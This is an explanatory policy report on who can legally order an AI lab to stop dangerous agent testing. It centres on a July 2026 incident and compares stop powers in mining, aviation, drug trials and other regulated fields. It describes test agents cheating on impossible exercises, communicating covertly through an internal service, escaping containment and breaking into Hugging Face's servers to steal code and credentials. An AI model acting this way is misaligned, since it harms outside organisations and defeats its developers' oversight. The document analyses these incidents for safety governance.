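# Who Can Order an AI Developer to Stop Dangerous Agent Testing

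## The July 2026 tests and what authority to halt means

AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little human involvement, using tools such as code, browsers and online accounts. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, usually called frontier developers or labs, run large numbers of agents on their own computers before releasing them to customers, and sometimes with no plan to release them. They do this partly to train the models and partly to find out what the models can do. Some of this testing is hazardous by design, because a lab has to let a model try to break into computers to find out whether it can.

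In July 2026, agents in such a test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got onto the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Fifteen state attorneys general afterwards told OpenAI to stop tests of this kind, but their letter was not legally binding. Congress has never passed a law that settles who can give an AI developer a binding order to stop. Possible sources of that authority are spread across laws on workplaces, drugs, exports and emergencies, most of which were written for other purposes.

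### The break-in at Hugging Face

Most of the facts come from two documents published on August 26, 2026. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs what the agents did from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models independently of the labs, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a safety research group. The three outside researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises at its invitation. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could redact non-public information, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they flag. They did not examine how OpenAI detected and handled the incident, so the information on those points comes mostly from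 OpenAI.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measure whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype that few OpenAI staff used and that the company never intended to release. Some of the exercises were accidentally impossible (no model has ever solved 198 of the 898), and agents stuck on these began to look for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a place to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues think these agents were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored.

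On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an internal software service as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Late on July 4 the agents overloaded the service and it went down. OpenAI then discovered that they had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the vulnerabilities it knew of and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. By July 8 agents had reached the public internet.

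The break-in lasted from Saturday, July 11 to Monday, July 13. Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used an account at another service, which OpenAI does not name.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, reports that the company's AI-assisted monitoring caught the intrusion and that its staff shut the intruder out and informed law enforcement. The company did not yet know whose model was responsible. Hugging Face says it cut off the intruder on July 13, and the agents' transcripts support this, although many of the agents had already stopped running early on July 12, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish.

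OpenAI took longer. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask about its own data. On July 19 it received an alert about a different problem, agents interfering with OpenAI's own infrastructure, and while investigating that alert it found stolen Hugging Face credentials on July 20. OpenAI thus traced the attack to itself a week after the intrusion ended and four days after Hugging Face had made it public. In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the anomalous activity and Hugging Face's with having "detected and stopped" it. Both accounts can be true, but Hugging Face stopped only the activity on its own servers and had no means of stopping the test. ExploitGym runs were still active at OpenAI on July 19, six days after the intrusion ended, and OpenAI's responders began to end them about five and a half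 hours after that day's alert.

Even then, OpenAI halted the work in stages. It blocked new ExploitGym runs by July 20, reported the research model's whole family shut down by July 23, ended training and all other use of the model on July 25, and on July 29 shut down one more version that it had missed. An order to "stop the test" could mean any of these steps, so whoever drafts one would have to specify which it requires.

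### Incidents at other labs

After OpenAI's disclosure, other labs reviewed their records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organizations. Anthropic had stopped all its cyber tests on July 23, the day the review began. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, among transcripts that its first scan had missed. A much wider search after that found no others as serious. Anthropic first attributed the incidents mostly to an operational mistake, a test environment that somebody had left connected to the internet. It later concluded that the models had also been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real.

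The outside firm Irregular had built those environments. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta attributed a break-in by one of its models to a misconfiguration at Irregular; Irregular replied that this was the fault Anthropic had already disclosed and involved no escape from a sandbox (a sealed test environment). According to Willison (2026), a blog on software and AI, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May during a test that Irregular ran, and that it had ended each intrusion after determining that the company was real. On July 28, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that an agent in one of its own tests had tried to plant malicious code in a public software project, and it stopped the related tests.

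These cases are milder than OpenAI's in one respect, since the models mostly used access that people had left open. But they are in a way more awkward for the question of who can halt a test. Anthropic reached two of the organizations involved in its first three incidents, and neither had noticed anything, so a power to halt tests only after a victim complains would not have helped them.

### Why labs test with the safeguards down

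A commercial model comes with filters that block, for example, requests to write attack software. If a lab leaves the filters on during a test, it measures the filters and the model together and learns little about what the model could do for somebody who got past them. OpenAI and Anthropic both give this reason for testing without the filters, and add that they need the result to decide how strong the released product's safeguards should be. Anthropic also says the practice is safe only if the test is properly contained. That condition now looks harder to meet, as Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

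Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* that talk of a rogue AI deflects blame from the company, because people decided to switch the safeguards off. For legal purposes this seems right, since an order to halt goes to people and overrides their decision to run a certain model in a certain way. OpenAI's follow-up experiments also support this view. When it ran the models with the instructions and surrounding software of the commercial ChatGPT, their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. So the danger came largely from the test configuration, which customers never see.

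This is why stopping a test differs from blocking a release. A ban on release keeps a model from customers but lets the lab keep running its own copies. The prototype that did most of the damage in July had no release to block. The government has shown that it can interrupt access to a finished product, as it did in June 2026 when its directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models, but the same step would not necessarily have affected a test. A long halt is not automatically the cautious choice, however, because a lab that has to stop testing also stops learning what its safeguards must withstand.

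### What counts as authority to halt

Authority to halt is the legal power to order a developer to stop a test that is under way. The order itself obliges the developer to stop, even if the developer disagrees that the test is dangerous. An agency may have this power and use it by issuing a stop order, without going to court first. A judge may have it and use it by issuing an injunction. If a test legally requires a permit, an agency can also stop it by suspending the permit.

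People often confuse the authority to halt with four other things. One is a duty to report, which a lab can fulfill by reporting a dangerous test on time, even if it continues the test. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law has dealt with halting machines and now AI systems, finds that American state AI statutes impose duties of reporting, assessment and disclosure but give nobody the power to interrupt a system in operation.

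Penalizing someone afterwards is also different from having the authority to halt a test. A June 2026 executive order told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The prospect of prosecution may well deter people, but a prosecutor acts on what has already happened, so a conviction comes too late to stop a test in progress.

The government can also request a delay without ordering one. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 under protest because the government asked it to. As Perez points out, the arrangement rested on voluntary agreements, so refusing would not have violated any order.

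Leverage is harder to distinguish from authority because it can work just as well. It is pressure that makes refusal harmful to a company that has no legal duty to comply. Gold recounts in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that early in 2026 the Defense Secretary declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to lift its limits on military uses of its models. The company did not give way, and in August a federal court ruled against the designation, though a related case is still pending. The attorneys general's letter to OpenAI was a request with some leverage behind it. A company that fears for its contracts or reputation may stop a test within the hour, faster than any court could make it. But authority matters when a company has weighed the pressure and decided to continue, because leverage has then failed.

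The developer always has authority over its own tests. OpenAI's on-call staff could have recommended ending the run on June 27. The company has since adopted a stricter rule, under which teams are expected to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes of being paged that an alert was false. OpenAI can change this rule at any time.

Perez used two language models to code 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80 percent of them. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational and economic harms, and mostly technical for agents. Machine-coded incident reports are rough evidence, but these suggest that an order to halt is only as effective as the lab's ability to carry it out. The legal question still matters, because in July OpenAI had the means to end its runs and used them once it understood what was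 happening.

### Six questions for every power

Perez also surveyed forty instruments of AI governance and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven, none of which gave a complete account of how a stop should work and when operation may resume. Laws made for other purposes leave gaps of the same sort. The following questions bring them out:

1. Who may use the power?
2. What evidence do they need?
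3. Does the power extend to internal testing, or only to products and their users?
4. How fast can it take effect?
5. Who reviews the order, and when?
6. What must the developer show, and to whom, before the test restarts?

In July, the evidence was split between records at Hugging Face and OpenAI, and it became convincing only when the two companies compared them. The outside researchers saw OpenAI's transcripts more than two weeks after the attack had ended, and only because OpenAI gave them access. OpenAI calculates that the monitoring it has since installed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. Even if that is correct, the page would have gone only to OpenAI. An official who must prove danger before acting, and who has no right to see the logs, would have been no better off.

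Speed matters because the agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face worker to administrator-level control across several clusters in under 13 hours. A procedure that requires a week's notice, which may be adequate for a factory with bad ventilation, would have begun after the damage was done and ended after the agents had gone. Quick orders are also more likely to be mistaken, which is why review belongs on the list. A lab that loses a useful test to a false alarm needs to be able to appeal quickly.

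The conditions for resuming tests get the least attention, and the events of July are a good reason to give them more. OpenAI interrupted its cyber tests after the outage of July 4. It repaired what it had found, judged the repair sufficient and restarted, and agents were on the internet within about a day. Anthropic was more careful later in the summer. It wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had restarted its internal cyber tests only after adding stronger isolation and a monitor that blocks escape attempts in real time, and that some high-risk training environments would stay paused until staff had reviewed them by hand. These conditions are sensible, but Anthropic both set them and decided when it had met them.

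### Two standard cases

The answers are easier to compare if every power faces the same facts.

In the escape case, a company discovers on a Friday evening that a lab's test agents are inside its servers. Its engineers can already tell whose agents they are, which took a week in July. They shut the agents out as best they can and call the lab, which refuses to stop the test. The model is an internal prototype with no release planned. The agents are still running on the lab's machines and could try to break into the same company again or into another. Who can compel the lab to stop by Monday? In July, OpenAI refused no one and ended the runs on the day of the alert that led it to investigate. The escape case adds a refusal because nobody needs authority to halt a test if the lab stops it voluntarily.

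In the warning case, an employee reports that a test now running is unsafe. For example, she has seen agents probing the boundaries of their environment and passing one another messages, and her superiors have decided that the run can continue. No agent has left the lab and nobody has been harmed, so there is no victim to go to court and no damage to show. Most of the evidence is in logs that only the lab can open. Can anybody order a halt, even one just long enough to find out whether she is right?

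On June 27, OpenAI was already somewhat past this position, because agents in other runs had reached the internet in May and an internal team had seen some of this activity. A halt that day would have come two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Whether it would have prevented the break-in depends on what OpenAI would have had to show before resuming testing.

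## Stop orders in mines, factories, aviation and offshore drilling

American safety regulators have had powers to stop dangerous work for decades, and a federal mine inspector has one of the strongest. An inspector who finds an imminent danger decides how much of the mine it affects and orders the operator to take almost everyone out of that area. The U.S. Code's *Title 30—Mineral Lands and Mining* does not require the inspector to ask a judge first. The *Mine Safety and Health Deskbook*, from the inspectors' agency, MSHA, gives the definition of imminent danger as a condition or practice that "could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm" before anyone can correct it, so the inspector does not have to wait for an accident. Under the U.S. Code's *Citations and orders*, public officials and qualified representatives of the miners may still enter the closed area, so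 a closure does not keep out investigators.

The order lasts until an inspector finds that the danger and the conditions that caused it no longer exist. The operator has 30 days to ask an independent commission for a hearing, but neither the commission nor a court may suspend the order in the meantime. Congress therefore put the risk of an inspector's mistake on the operator until the hearing. If the operator disobeys, the Labor Secretary must still sue for an injunction, but the judge mainly has to decide whether the operator disobeyed, which is easier to settle over a weekend than whether a danger exists.

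Under mining law, closing an area takes longer when the danger is not yet imminent. If existing technology cannot fix a worrying condition, the inspector gives the operator a notice, and the Secretary can close the area only after an investigation and an opportunity for a public hearing.

### Direct orders and petitions to a court

An inspector in a factory or office has much less power. Under the workplace safety law (*Injunction proceedings*, U.S. Code section 662), an inspector who finds a danger of death or serious physical harm tells the workers and the employer, and recommends that the Labor Secretary go to court. Only a federal judge can order the work to stop, and an order issued without notice to the employer lasts at most five days.

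Congress chose this arrangement deliberately. The Senate's version of the 1970 law would have let Labor Department officials temporarily shut down a plant themselves, but the committee that reconciled the House and Senate bills removed that power, according to the Supreme Court in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980). Workers received a weaker remedy, which lets employees who may be injured ask a judge to compel the Secretary to go to court if the Secretary arbitrarily fails to do so. Workers in one federal appeal argued in their *Opening Brief* (2022) that they could use this remedy whenever the agency had arbitrarily failed to act on an imminent danger, with no further conditions. They lost the appeal in 2023.

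The Administrator of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), like the mine inspector, can issue a binding order directly. The U.S. Code's *Regulations and orders* requires only that the Administrator be "of the opinion" that an air safety emergency exists and needs immediate action. The Administrator can issue the order without notice, but the FAA must then begin a proceeding about the emergency at once.

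The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can make an order effective immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if a violation was willful. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Orders*, the recipient can ask a hearing officer to lift the immediate effect by arguing that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". NRC staff must respond within five days and persuade the officer that they have adequate evidence, but the order stays in force while the officer decides. The NRC can also issue these orders against individuals. According to its *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015), the agency barred a former employee of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant from the industry for five years, effective immediately, in January 2006, and the ruling in his case came in 2009.

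Under section 303 of the Clean Air Act (*Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) normally has to sue, and can issue its own order only if a lawsuit would not protect the public promptly enough. The EPA must first consult state and local authorities and try to confirm its information. Until 1990, such an order lapsed after 24 hours unless the EPA had sued by then. Congress extended the limit to 60 days.

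| | Mines | Workplaces | Aviation | Air pollution | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may use it?** | Any authorized inspector | A judge, if the Labor Secretary petitions | FAA Administrator | EPA Administrator | NRC |
| **On what evidence?** | A finding of imminent danger | Danger of death or serious physical harm before ordinary enforcement could remove it | Administrator's opinion that a safety emergency requires immediate action | Evidence of imminent and substantial endangerment from pollution, and a lawsuit too slow | Adequate evidence that safety requires immediate effect, or that a violation was willful |
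| **Does it reach internal AI testing?** | No | Possibly, if the danger is physical | Only if air safety is at stake | Only the lab's air pollution | Only people and firms under NRC jurisdiction |
| **How fast?** | On the spot | When the judge rules | Immediately | Immediately, after consultation | Immediately |
| **Who reviews it?** | Commission, on request within 30 days; no suspension meanwhile | The judge, before the order issues | Federal appeals court, on a petition within 60 days | A court, if the EPA sues to extend the order | Hearing officer, on request; no suspension meanwhile |
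| **What must happen before restart?** | An inspector finds the danger and its causes gone | What the judge requires | What the FAA requires | No set test; the order may simply expire | What the NRC requires |

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

An agency that can act at once still has to decide when it knows enough. In March 2019, aviation regulators around the world had nearly the same facts but made that decision on different days.

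A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. The next day, China ordered its airlines to stop flying the aircraft, and Indonesia followed nine hours later. Britain, Australia, India, Singapore and the European Union acted on March 12. Canada acted on March 13. The United States, where the planes were built, acted later that day, after 51 other regulators had grounded them.

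The American and European regulators disagreed about whether flights should continue without evidence that the two crashes were connected. On March 11, the FAA told its foreign counterparts in its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019) that it had received no data that would let it draw conclusions or act. It already expected to require changes by April to the flight-control software that investigators later blamed for both crashes. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had no better access to the investigation, but its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2019) suspended all flights of the aircraft because the agency could not rule out that the crashes had similar causes.

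Some of the FAA's own staff agreed with the Europeans. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that engineers in the Seattle office had recommended a grounding while the investigation went on, NBC San Diego reported. One engineer drafted a risk analysis on March 12 that put the danger at more than 13 times the level in the agency's guidelines. An FAA official took this to mean a 25 percent chance of another accident within 60 days, according to Reuters. But the engineer had not finished the analysis, and no manager had reviewed it. CNN noted that other data suggested the crashes were unrelated. The inspector general concluded that the FAA had broadly followed its own process, and that the process left a great deal to engineers' judgment, HSToday reported. Such disputes are probably inevitable when an emergency power has no rule for incomplete evidence.

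On March 13 investigators obtained new information from the wreckage, and refined satellite data showed similarities between the two flights. President Trump announced the grounding that afternoon (Reints, 2019, *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes*). The FAA's order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), was based on "the possibility of a shared cause", so even the slower regulator acted on evidence well short of proof. The FAA acted three days after the second crash, about as long as officials would have in the escape case.

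The FAA's order was also specific, stopping passenger service but letting work on the remedy continue. Planes in the air could finish their flights but could not take off again. Airlines could get permits to fly empty planes to storage or repair, and Boeing could fly experimental aircraft to certify design changes. An order against an AI test would need a similar exception if the lab has to run the model to find out what went wrong.

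The grounding lasted 20 months. According to the FAA notice that ended it, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), the agency proposed the repairs in August 2020 and considered public comments before approving Boeing's amended design on November 17. The next day it issued a directive requiring owners to make the corrections before further flight. Pilots also needed new training. Boeing could not decide for itself that its software repairs were sufficient, as OpenAI did before resuming its cyber tests on July 7.

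A grounding can be short. In January 2024, after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, the FAA grounded 171 planes within hours and let each return once it had passed an inspection. The first planes were back in service in about three weeks. Inspectors could see whether a panel was secure, but the 2019 problem was in software that Boeing had to redesign. A model's tendency to attack other computers looks more like the software problem.

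The FAA also knew which planes it was stopping. Its March 11 notice put the number of planes at 387 worldwide, including 74 registered in the United States, and named all 59 operators. No public agency has a similar list of the tests AI labs are running.

### The drilling moratorium of 2010

A regulator can also issue a stop order that is too broad. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. On May 28, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar imposed a six-month ban on drilling new wells in water deeper than 500 feet. Companies that supplied and serviced the rigs sued on June 7, according to the law firm Jackson Walker (2016). One group of these companies had more than 10,000 employees, according to the court's *Order and Reasons* (2010).

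Judge Martin Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al* (2010), blocked the moratorium on June 22, 25 days after it began. His *Preliminary Injunction* (2010) prohibited the government from enforcing it until a full trial. (How judges decide on such injunctions comes up with the lawsuits that state attorneys general can bring.)

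Salazar did have the power to suspend drilling. The department could impose a moratorium if drilling would create an unacceptable risk of serious or irreparable harm, according to Schiff's *Administrative law and the Deepwater Horizon disaster* (2010). The judge objected to how Salazar had justified the decision. American courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious", which in practice often means badly explained. According to ELR's digest of *Hornbeck Offshore Servs. v. Salazar* (2010), the judge saw no evidence that Salazar had weighed safety against the policy of developing offshore leases, or had considered any alternative to a general ban. He also objected that the government had treated every deepwater rig as an imminent danger after one had failed for reasons nobody yet fully understood. The department's report had weakened its case further because it gave the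 impression that outside experts had endorsed the moratorium, when several had not.

The Center for Progressive Reform's *Judge's Injunction Blocking Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling Discounts Statutory Intent* (2010) argued that the judge had ignored the emergency and Congress's intention that drilling should stop when necessary to protect the environment. In Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, the attorney David Guest compared the ban to grounding a fleet of jets after one has crashed. The comparison is good in one way, since regulators in both situations stop an activity to find out why it failed. But airliners of one model share a design, while the rigs in the Gulf differed in design, equipment and operator. The FAA in 2019 also had two crashes to compare, while Salazar had only one blowout.

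The same distinction would matter for AI. An order that stops one lab's test after its agents have escaped resembles the grounding. If an agency stopped every lab's cyber tests because one lab had failed to contain its agents, it would have to explain why the others were likely to fail too. The incidents that other labs disclosed this summer would help it make that case. Congress can also explicitly authorize industry-wide orders, as it did for pipelines in 2016. PHMSA, the federal pipeline regulator, can now issue emergency orders against imminent hazards shared by a group of operators.

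The companies' victory had little effect on drilling. A federal appeals court refused to reinstate the moratorium, but on July 12 Salazar withdrew it and issued another. He gave fuller reasons for the new one and defined the banned drilling by equipment instead of depth. He lifted it in October, some weeks before it was due to expire. Judge Feldman held the department in contempt for imposing the second moratorium, according to ELR, and ordered it to pay the companies' legal fees. The appeals court reversed the contempt ruling in 2012 because the injunction had not prohibited a new moratorium. A federal report of September 2010 estimated that the ban would temporarily reduce Gulf Coast employment by 8,000 to 12,000 jobs.

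This history is mildly encouraging for an agency that needs only a short halt, because the companies took more than two weeks to get an injunction and the tests at issue in July ran for hours or days. An agency that wants a halt of several months has to build the record supporting it from the start.

### Workers who refuse or stop work

Workers sometimes see a danger before any official does, and American law gives them limited rights to act on it. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall*, two maintenance workers at an appliance factory in Ohio refused to step onto a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor. A colleague had fallen through it to his death less than two weeks before. Their foreman sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift, and the company reprimanded them. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld a Labor Department regulation that forbids employers to punish such a refusal.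 The regulation protects workers if they reasonably fear death or serious injury and reasonably believe they have no less drastic alternative, such as waiting for an inspector. But it only lets workers refuse to do the task themselves. The employer can give the task to somebody else or keep the production line running, and does not have to pay for the time not worked.

California's safety rule for oil refineries, in force since 2017, goes further. Any employee, including a contractor's employee, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm, and may recommend a shutdown. The qualified operator in charge of a unit has the authority to shut it down, and management cannot lawfully remove that authority. The closest counterpart at a lab would be an on-call engineer with a legal right to end a run. OpenAI gave its teams a comparable instruction after July, but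 only as company policy.

This kind of authority works only if people use it. Perez describes the death of Steven McCluskey, who fell on an escalator at a Boston-area transit station in February 2026 and got caught in the steps. Anyone present could have pressed the stop button, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee pressed it. Lab employees would have more to lose than those riders, because a researcher who ends an expensive run without good reason has to explain it to her managers.

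### Whether these laws reach an AI lab

Most of these powers clearly do not cover AI agent testing. Mine-safety orders apply to mines, and the NRC has jurisdiction over nuclear facilities and materials. The EPA could act against dangerous emissions from gas turbines that power a lab's computers, but the pollution itself would have to be the danger, regardless of what the computers were doing. The FAA's power is slightly less restricted because Congress did not list who may receive an emergency order. If test agents got into an airline's flight systems, the FAA could argue that the lab's test was part of an air-safety emergency. That argument would be novel, and it would not help a company like Hugging Face.

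The workplace law is the most likely of these to apply to agent testing. It covers dangerous practices in "any place of employment", which includes an AI developer's offices and data centers, and it does not distinguish between making a product and testing one. If agents controlled equipment in a biology laboratory and endangered the staff, the Labor Secretary could clearly petition a court to stop them.

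It is less clear whether harm to outsiders counts. The best argument that it does is that Congress referred in section 662(a) to a danger of "death or serious physical harm" without specifying to whom. Congress was more specific elsewhere in the same law, in the U.S. Code's *Occupational Safety and Health* (2022), where an employer's general duty is to protect "his employees" and the right to compel the Secretary to act belongs to an employee who may be injured. A court could therefore reasonably infer that Congress deliberately did not specify the victims in section 662(a).

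The arguments against using section 662 to protect the public are stronger. Congress passed the law to protect workers, and it requires the inspector to warn employees and employers but doesn't mention neighbors or the public. A judge's temporary order also lasts only while the government pursues an enforcement case, which normally concerns duties owed to employees. In 2022 the Supreme Court blocked a workplace rule on COVID-19 vaccination and testing because the law authorizes workplace safety standards, not broad public health measures. A court that took this view would probably refuse to use section 662 to protect people unconnected to the workplace.

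Workers at other companies are an intermediate case. Federal inspectors already cite employers who endanger another firm's employees at a shared site, such as a construction project. If a lab's agents took over the controls of a chemical plant, the people in danger would at least be workers in a place of employment. But the lab and the plant would be connected only through the internet, and no court has extended an employer's responsibility that far.

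In the escape case, the petition could be fast enough, since a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order over a weekend. The more basic obstacle is that agents stealing credentials and code from a software company do not threaten death or serious physical harm to anyone inside or outside the lab. The petition would fail unless the agents had reached something like a hospital or a power plant.

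In the warning case, the employee could ask for an inspection, and an inspector could enter the lab and question people in private. No other official in the table could do as much for her. The inspector would still need a reason to expect serious physical harm, and agents probing the edges of their environment would not be reason enough by itself. *Whirlpool* would not protect her if she refused to work on the test, because she is not afraid for her own life.

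State law does not close the gap. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco. Under section 6325 of California's Labor Code, the state's workplace agency can prohibit the use of dangerous equipment and attach a notice to it without going to court, a power Congress denied to federal inspectors. A computer cluster might well count as equipment. But the hazard must be to employees, and the section lacks the federal wording that leaves some room to cover dangers to outsiders.

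Officials who are unsure whether they have a power may delay using it. The EPA's inspector general found that the agency's regional office had enough information by June 2015 to issue an emergency order over the contaminated drinking water in Flint, Michigan. The office did not issue one, mainly because its officials mistakenly believed they lacked the authority, and the EPA issued its order only in January 2016. Labor Department lawyers could easily make the same mistake if they had to decide over a weekend whether section 662 protects outsiders.

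## Permission to experiment: drug trials, driverless cars and rocket launches

An employer is generally free to carry on work unless a workplace inspector finds a danger in it. For some experiments, lawmakers instead require a company to get a public agency's permission first. These include giving an untested drug to patients, testing a car with nobody at the wheel on a California road and launching a large rocket. The agency can stop the experiment by withdrawing permission, and the company then has to satisfy the agency that it is safe to start again.

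No AI test needs a permit of this kind. The June 2026 executive order that told the Attorney General to prioritize AI break-ins also disclaims, as Perez notes, any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing new models. Rules on drugs, cars and rockets are still the closest comparison, because they apply to experiments, not just to finished products.

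### The clinical hold

A company that wants to test a new drug on people, called the sponsor, first files an application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under federal regulations (eCFR), the sponsor may begin the trial 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects. Officials therefore cannot block a trial merely by failing to act on the application.

The FDA objects by imposing a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends a running one. Section 355(i)(3) of the U.S. Code's title on food and drugs allows a hold "at any time" if the drug poses an unreasonable risk to the people in the trial. Congress also let the agency add grounds by regulation, and the grounds it added matter more for AI. The FDA can stop an early trial if the doctors running it are unqualified, if the brochure that informs them about the drug is misleading or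 materially incomplete, or if the sponsor has not supplied enough information to assess the risks. The last ground lets officials stop a trial without showing that the drug is dangerous.

Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, the FDA first tries to resolve the problem with the sponsor through discussion. If that fails, the head of the division reviewing the drug can order a clinical hold by telephone, identifying the studies and briefly giving the reason. The FDA's *Manual of Policies and Procedures* (2018) reserves this decision for division directors and acting directors, so a single mid-level official can make it. The sponsor must then stop enrolling people and take existing patients off the drug, unless the FDA lets those patients continue for their own safety. The FDA must send a written explanation within 30 days.

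To restart the trial, the sponsor corrects the problem and asks the FDA in writing to lift the hold. The agency has 30 days from receiving a complete response to answer with reasons. If it misses the deadline, the trial stays stopped, even though the trial could originally begin without a reply from the FDA. A sponsor who disagrees can ask the FDA to reconsider, but the hold continues in the meantime. If there is an immediate and substantial danger to health, the director of one of the FDA's centers can end permission for the whole investigation at once, and the sponsor gets a hearing afterwards.

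A dispute in July 2025 showed how much easier it can be for the FDA to stop an experiment than a product. Three patients had died, apparently of liver failure, after receiving gene therapies made by Sarepta Therapeutics. On July 18 the FDA put the company's trials for one form of muscular dystrophy on hold. It was also worried about Elevidys, an approved Sarepta therapy that uses the same type of virus to carry genes into the body, but it only asked Sarepta to stop shipping it, and Sarepta refused. The company gave in a few days later, citing its working relationship with the regulator, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta Concedes to FDA Request, Suspends US Shipments of Elevidys*. The binding hold on the trials may have changed less than the request did, since Global Genes reported that Sarepta had already announced a pause in all but one of the trial programs for business reasons.

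The situation for AI was reversed in the summer of 2026. The government could interrupt Anthropic's released models, but internal tests did not run on a government permission that it could withdraw.

### Ethics boards and pathogen laboratories

Drug trials also need approval from an institutional review board, an ethics committee that often belongs to the university or hospital doing the research. The board can suspend research that departs from its requirements or has been associated with unexpected serious harm to participants. This power comes from section 46.113 of the federal rules on human research (45 CFR) for studies the government conducts or funds, and from a similar FDA rule for drug trials. The board must state its reasons and promptly inform the researcher, the institution and the responsible federal agency. The institution's managers may reject a study the board has approved,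 but they may not overrule a rejection.

This arrangement is attractive for the warning case because a committee inside the institution can examine the evidence on the day somebody complains. An AI lab could already give an internal safety committee the same power, but without a law behind it, management could withdraw it at any time. The existing rules do not help because they protect human research subjects, and an agent test normally has none. OpenAI's experiment affected Hugging Face's staff, but they were not its subjects in the legal sense.

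The main fear with dangerous pathogens, as with AI agents, is that they will escape containment. A laboratory that wants to hold Ebola virus, for example, must register with the federal government. Under federal public health regulations (42 CFR 73.8), the Health Secretary can suspend the registration if the laboratory breaks the program's rules or if public health and safety require it. The laboratory must then immediately stop using the pathogens covered by the order and secure them against theft, loss or release. An order to stop an AI test would similarly need to require the developer to secure the model, because the developer still has it after the test ends.

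The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which runs the program for human pathogens, has used this power against another part of the government. In July 2019 it halted such work at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, over failures in containment procedures and wastewater treatment. The Army reported that no pathogen had escaped. The CDC let some of the work resume in November and the rest the following spring. This is the closest precedent here to the warning case, because the CDC acted on weak containment alone, with no known victim.

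### Cruise and the missing video

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard and stopped, then started to pull over with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

Cruise met the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the highway patrol the next day. The California DMV (2023) states in its suspension order that the video it saw at this meeting ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not disclose the later movement. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. It asked for the rest of the footage, received it on October 13 and suspended Cruise's driverless testing permit on October 24, effective immediately. A Cruise spokesperson said the company had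 shared the material swiftly and proactively.

The DMV gave two reasons for stopping the tests. One was that Cruise's cars "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a pedestrian is involved. The car in the crash had been operating under a separate permit for commercial service, but the DMV was concerned that the test cars could behave the same way and would not leave them on the road while it found out. The other reason was the omission, which had made it harder for officials to evaluate the cars. Under a similar rule for AI, a regulator could stop a test because the lab had shown it only part of an agent's transcript.

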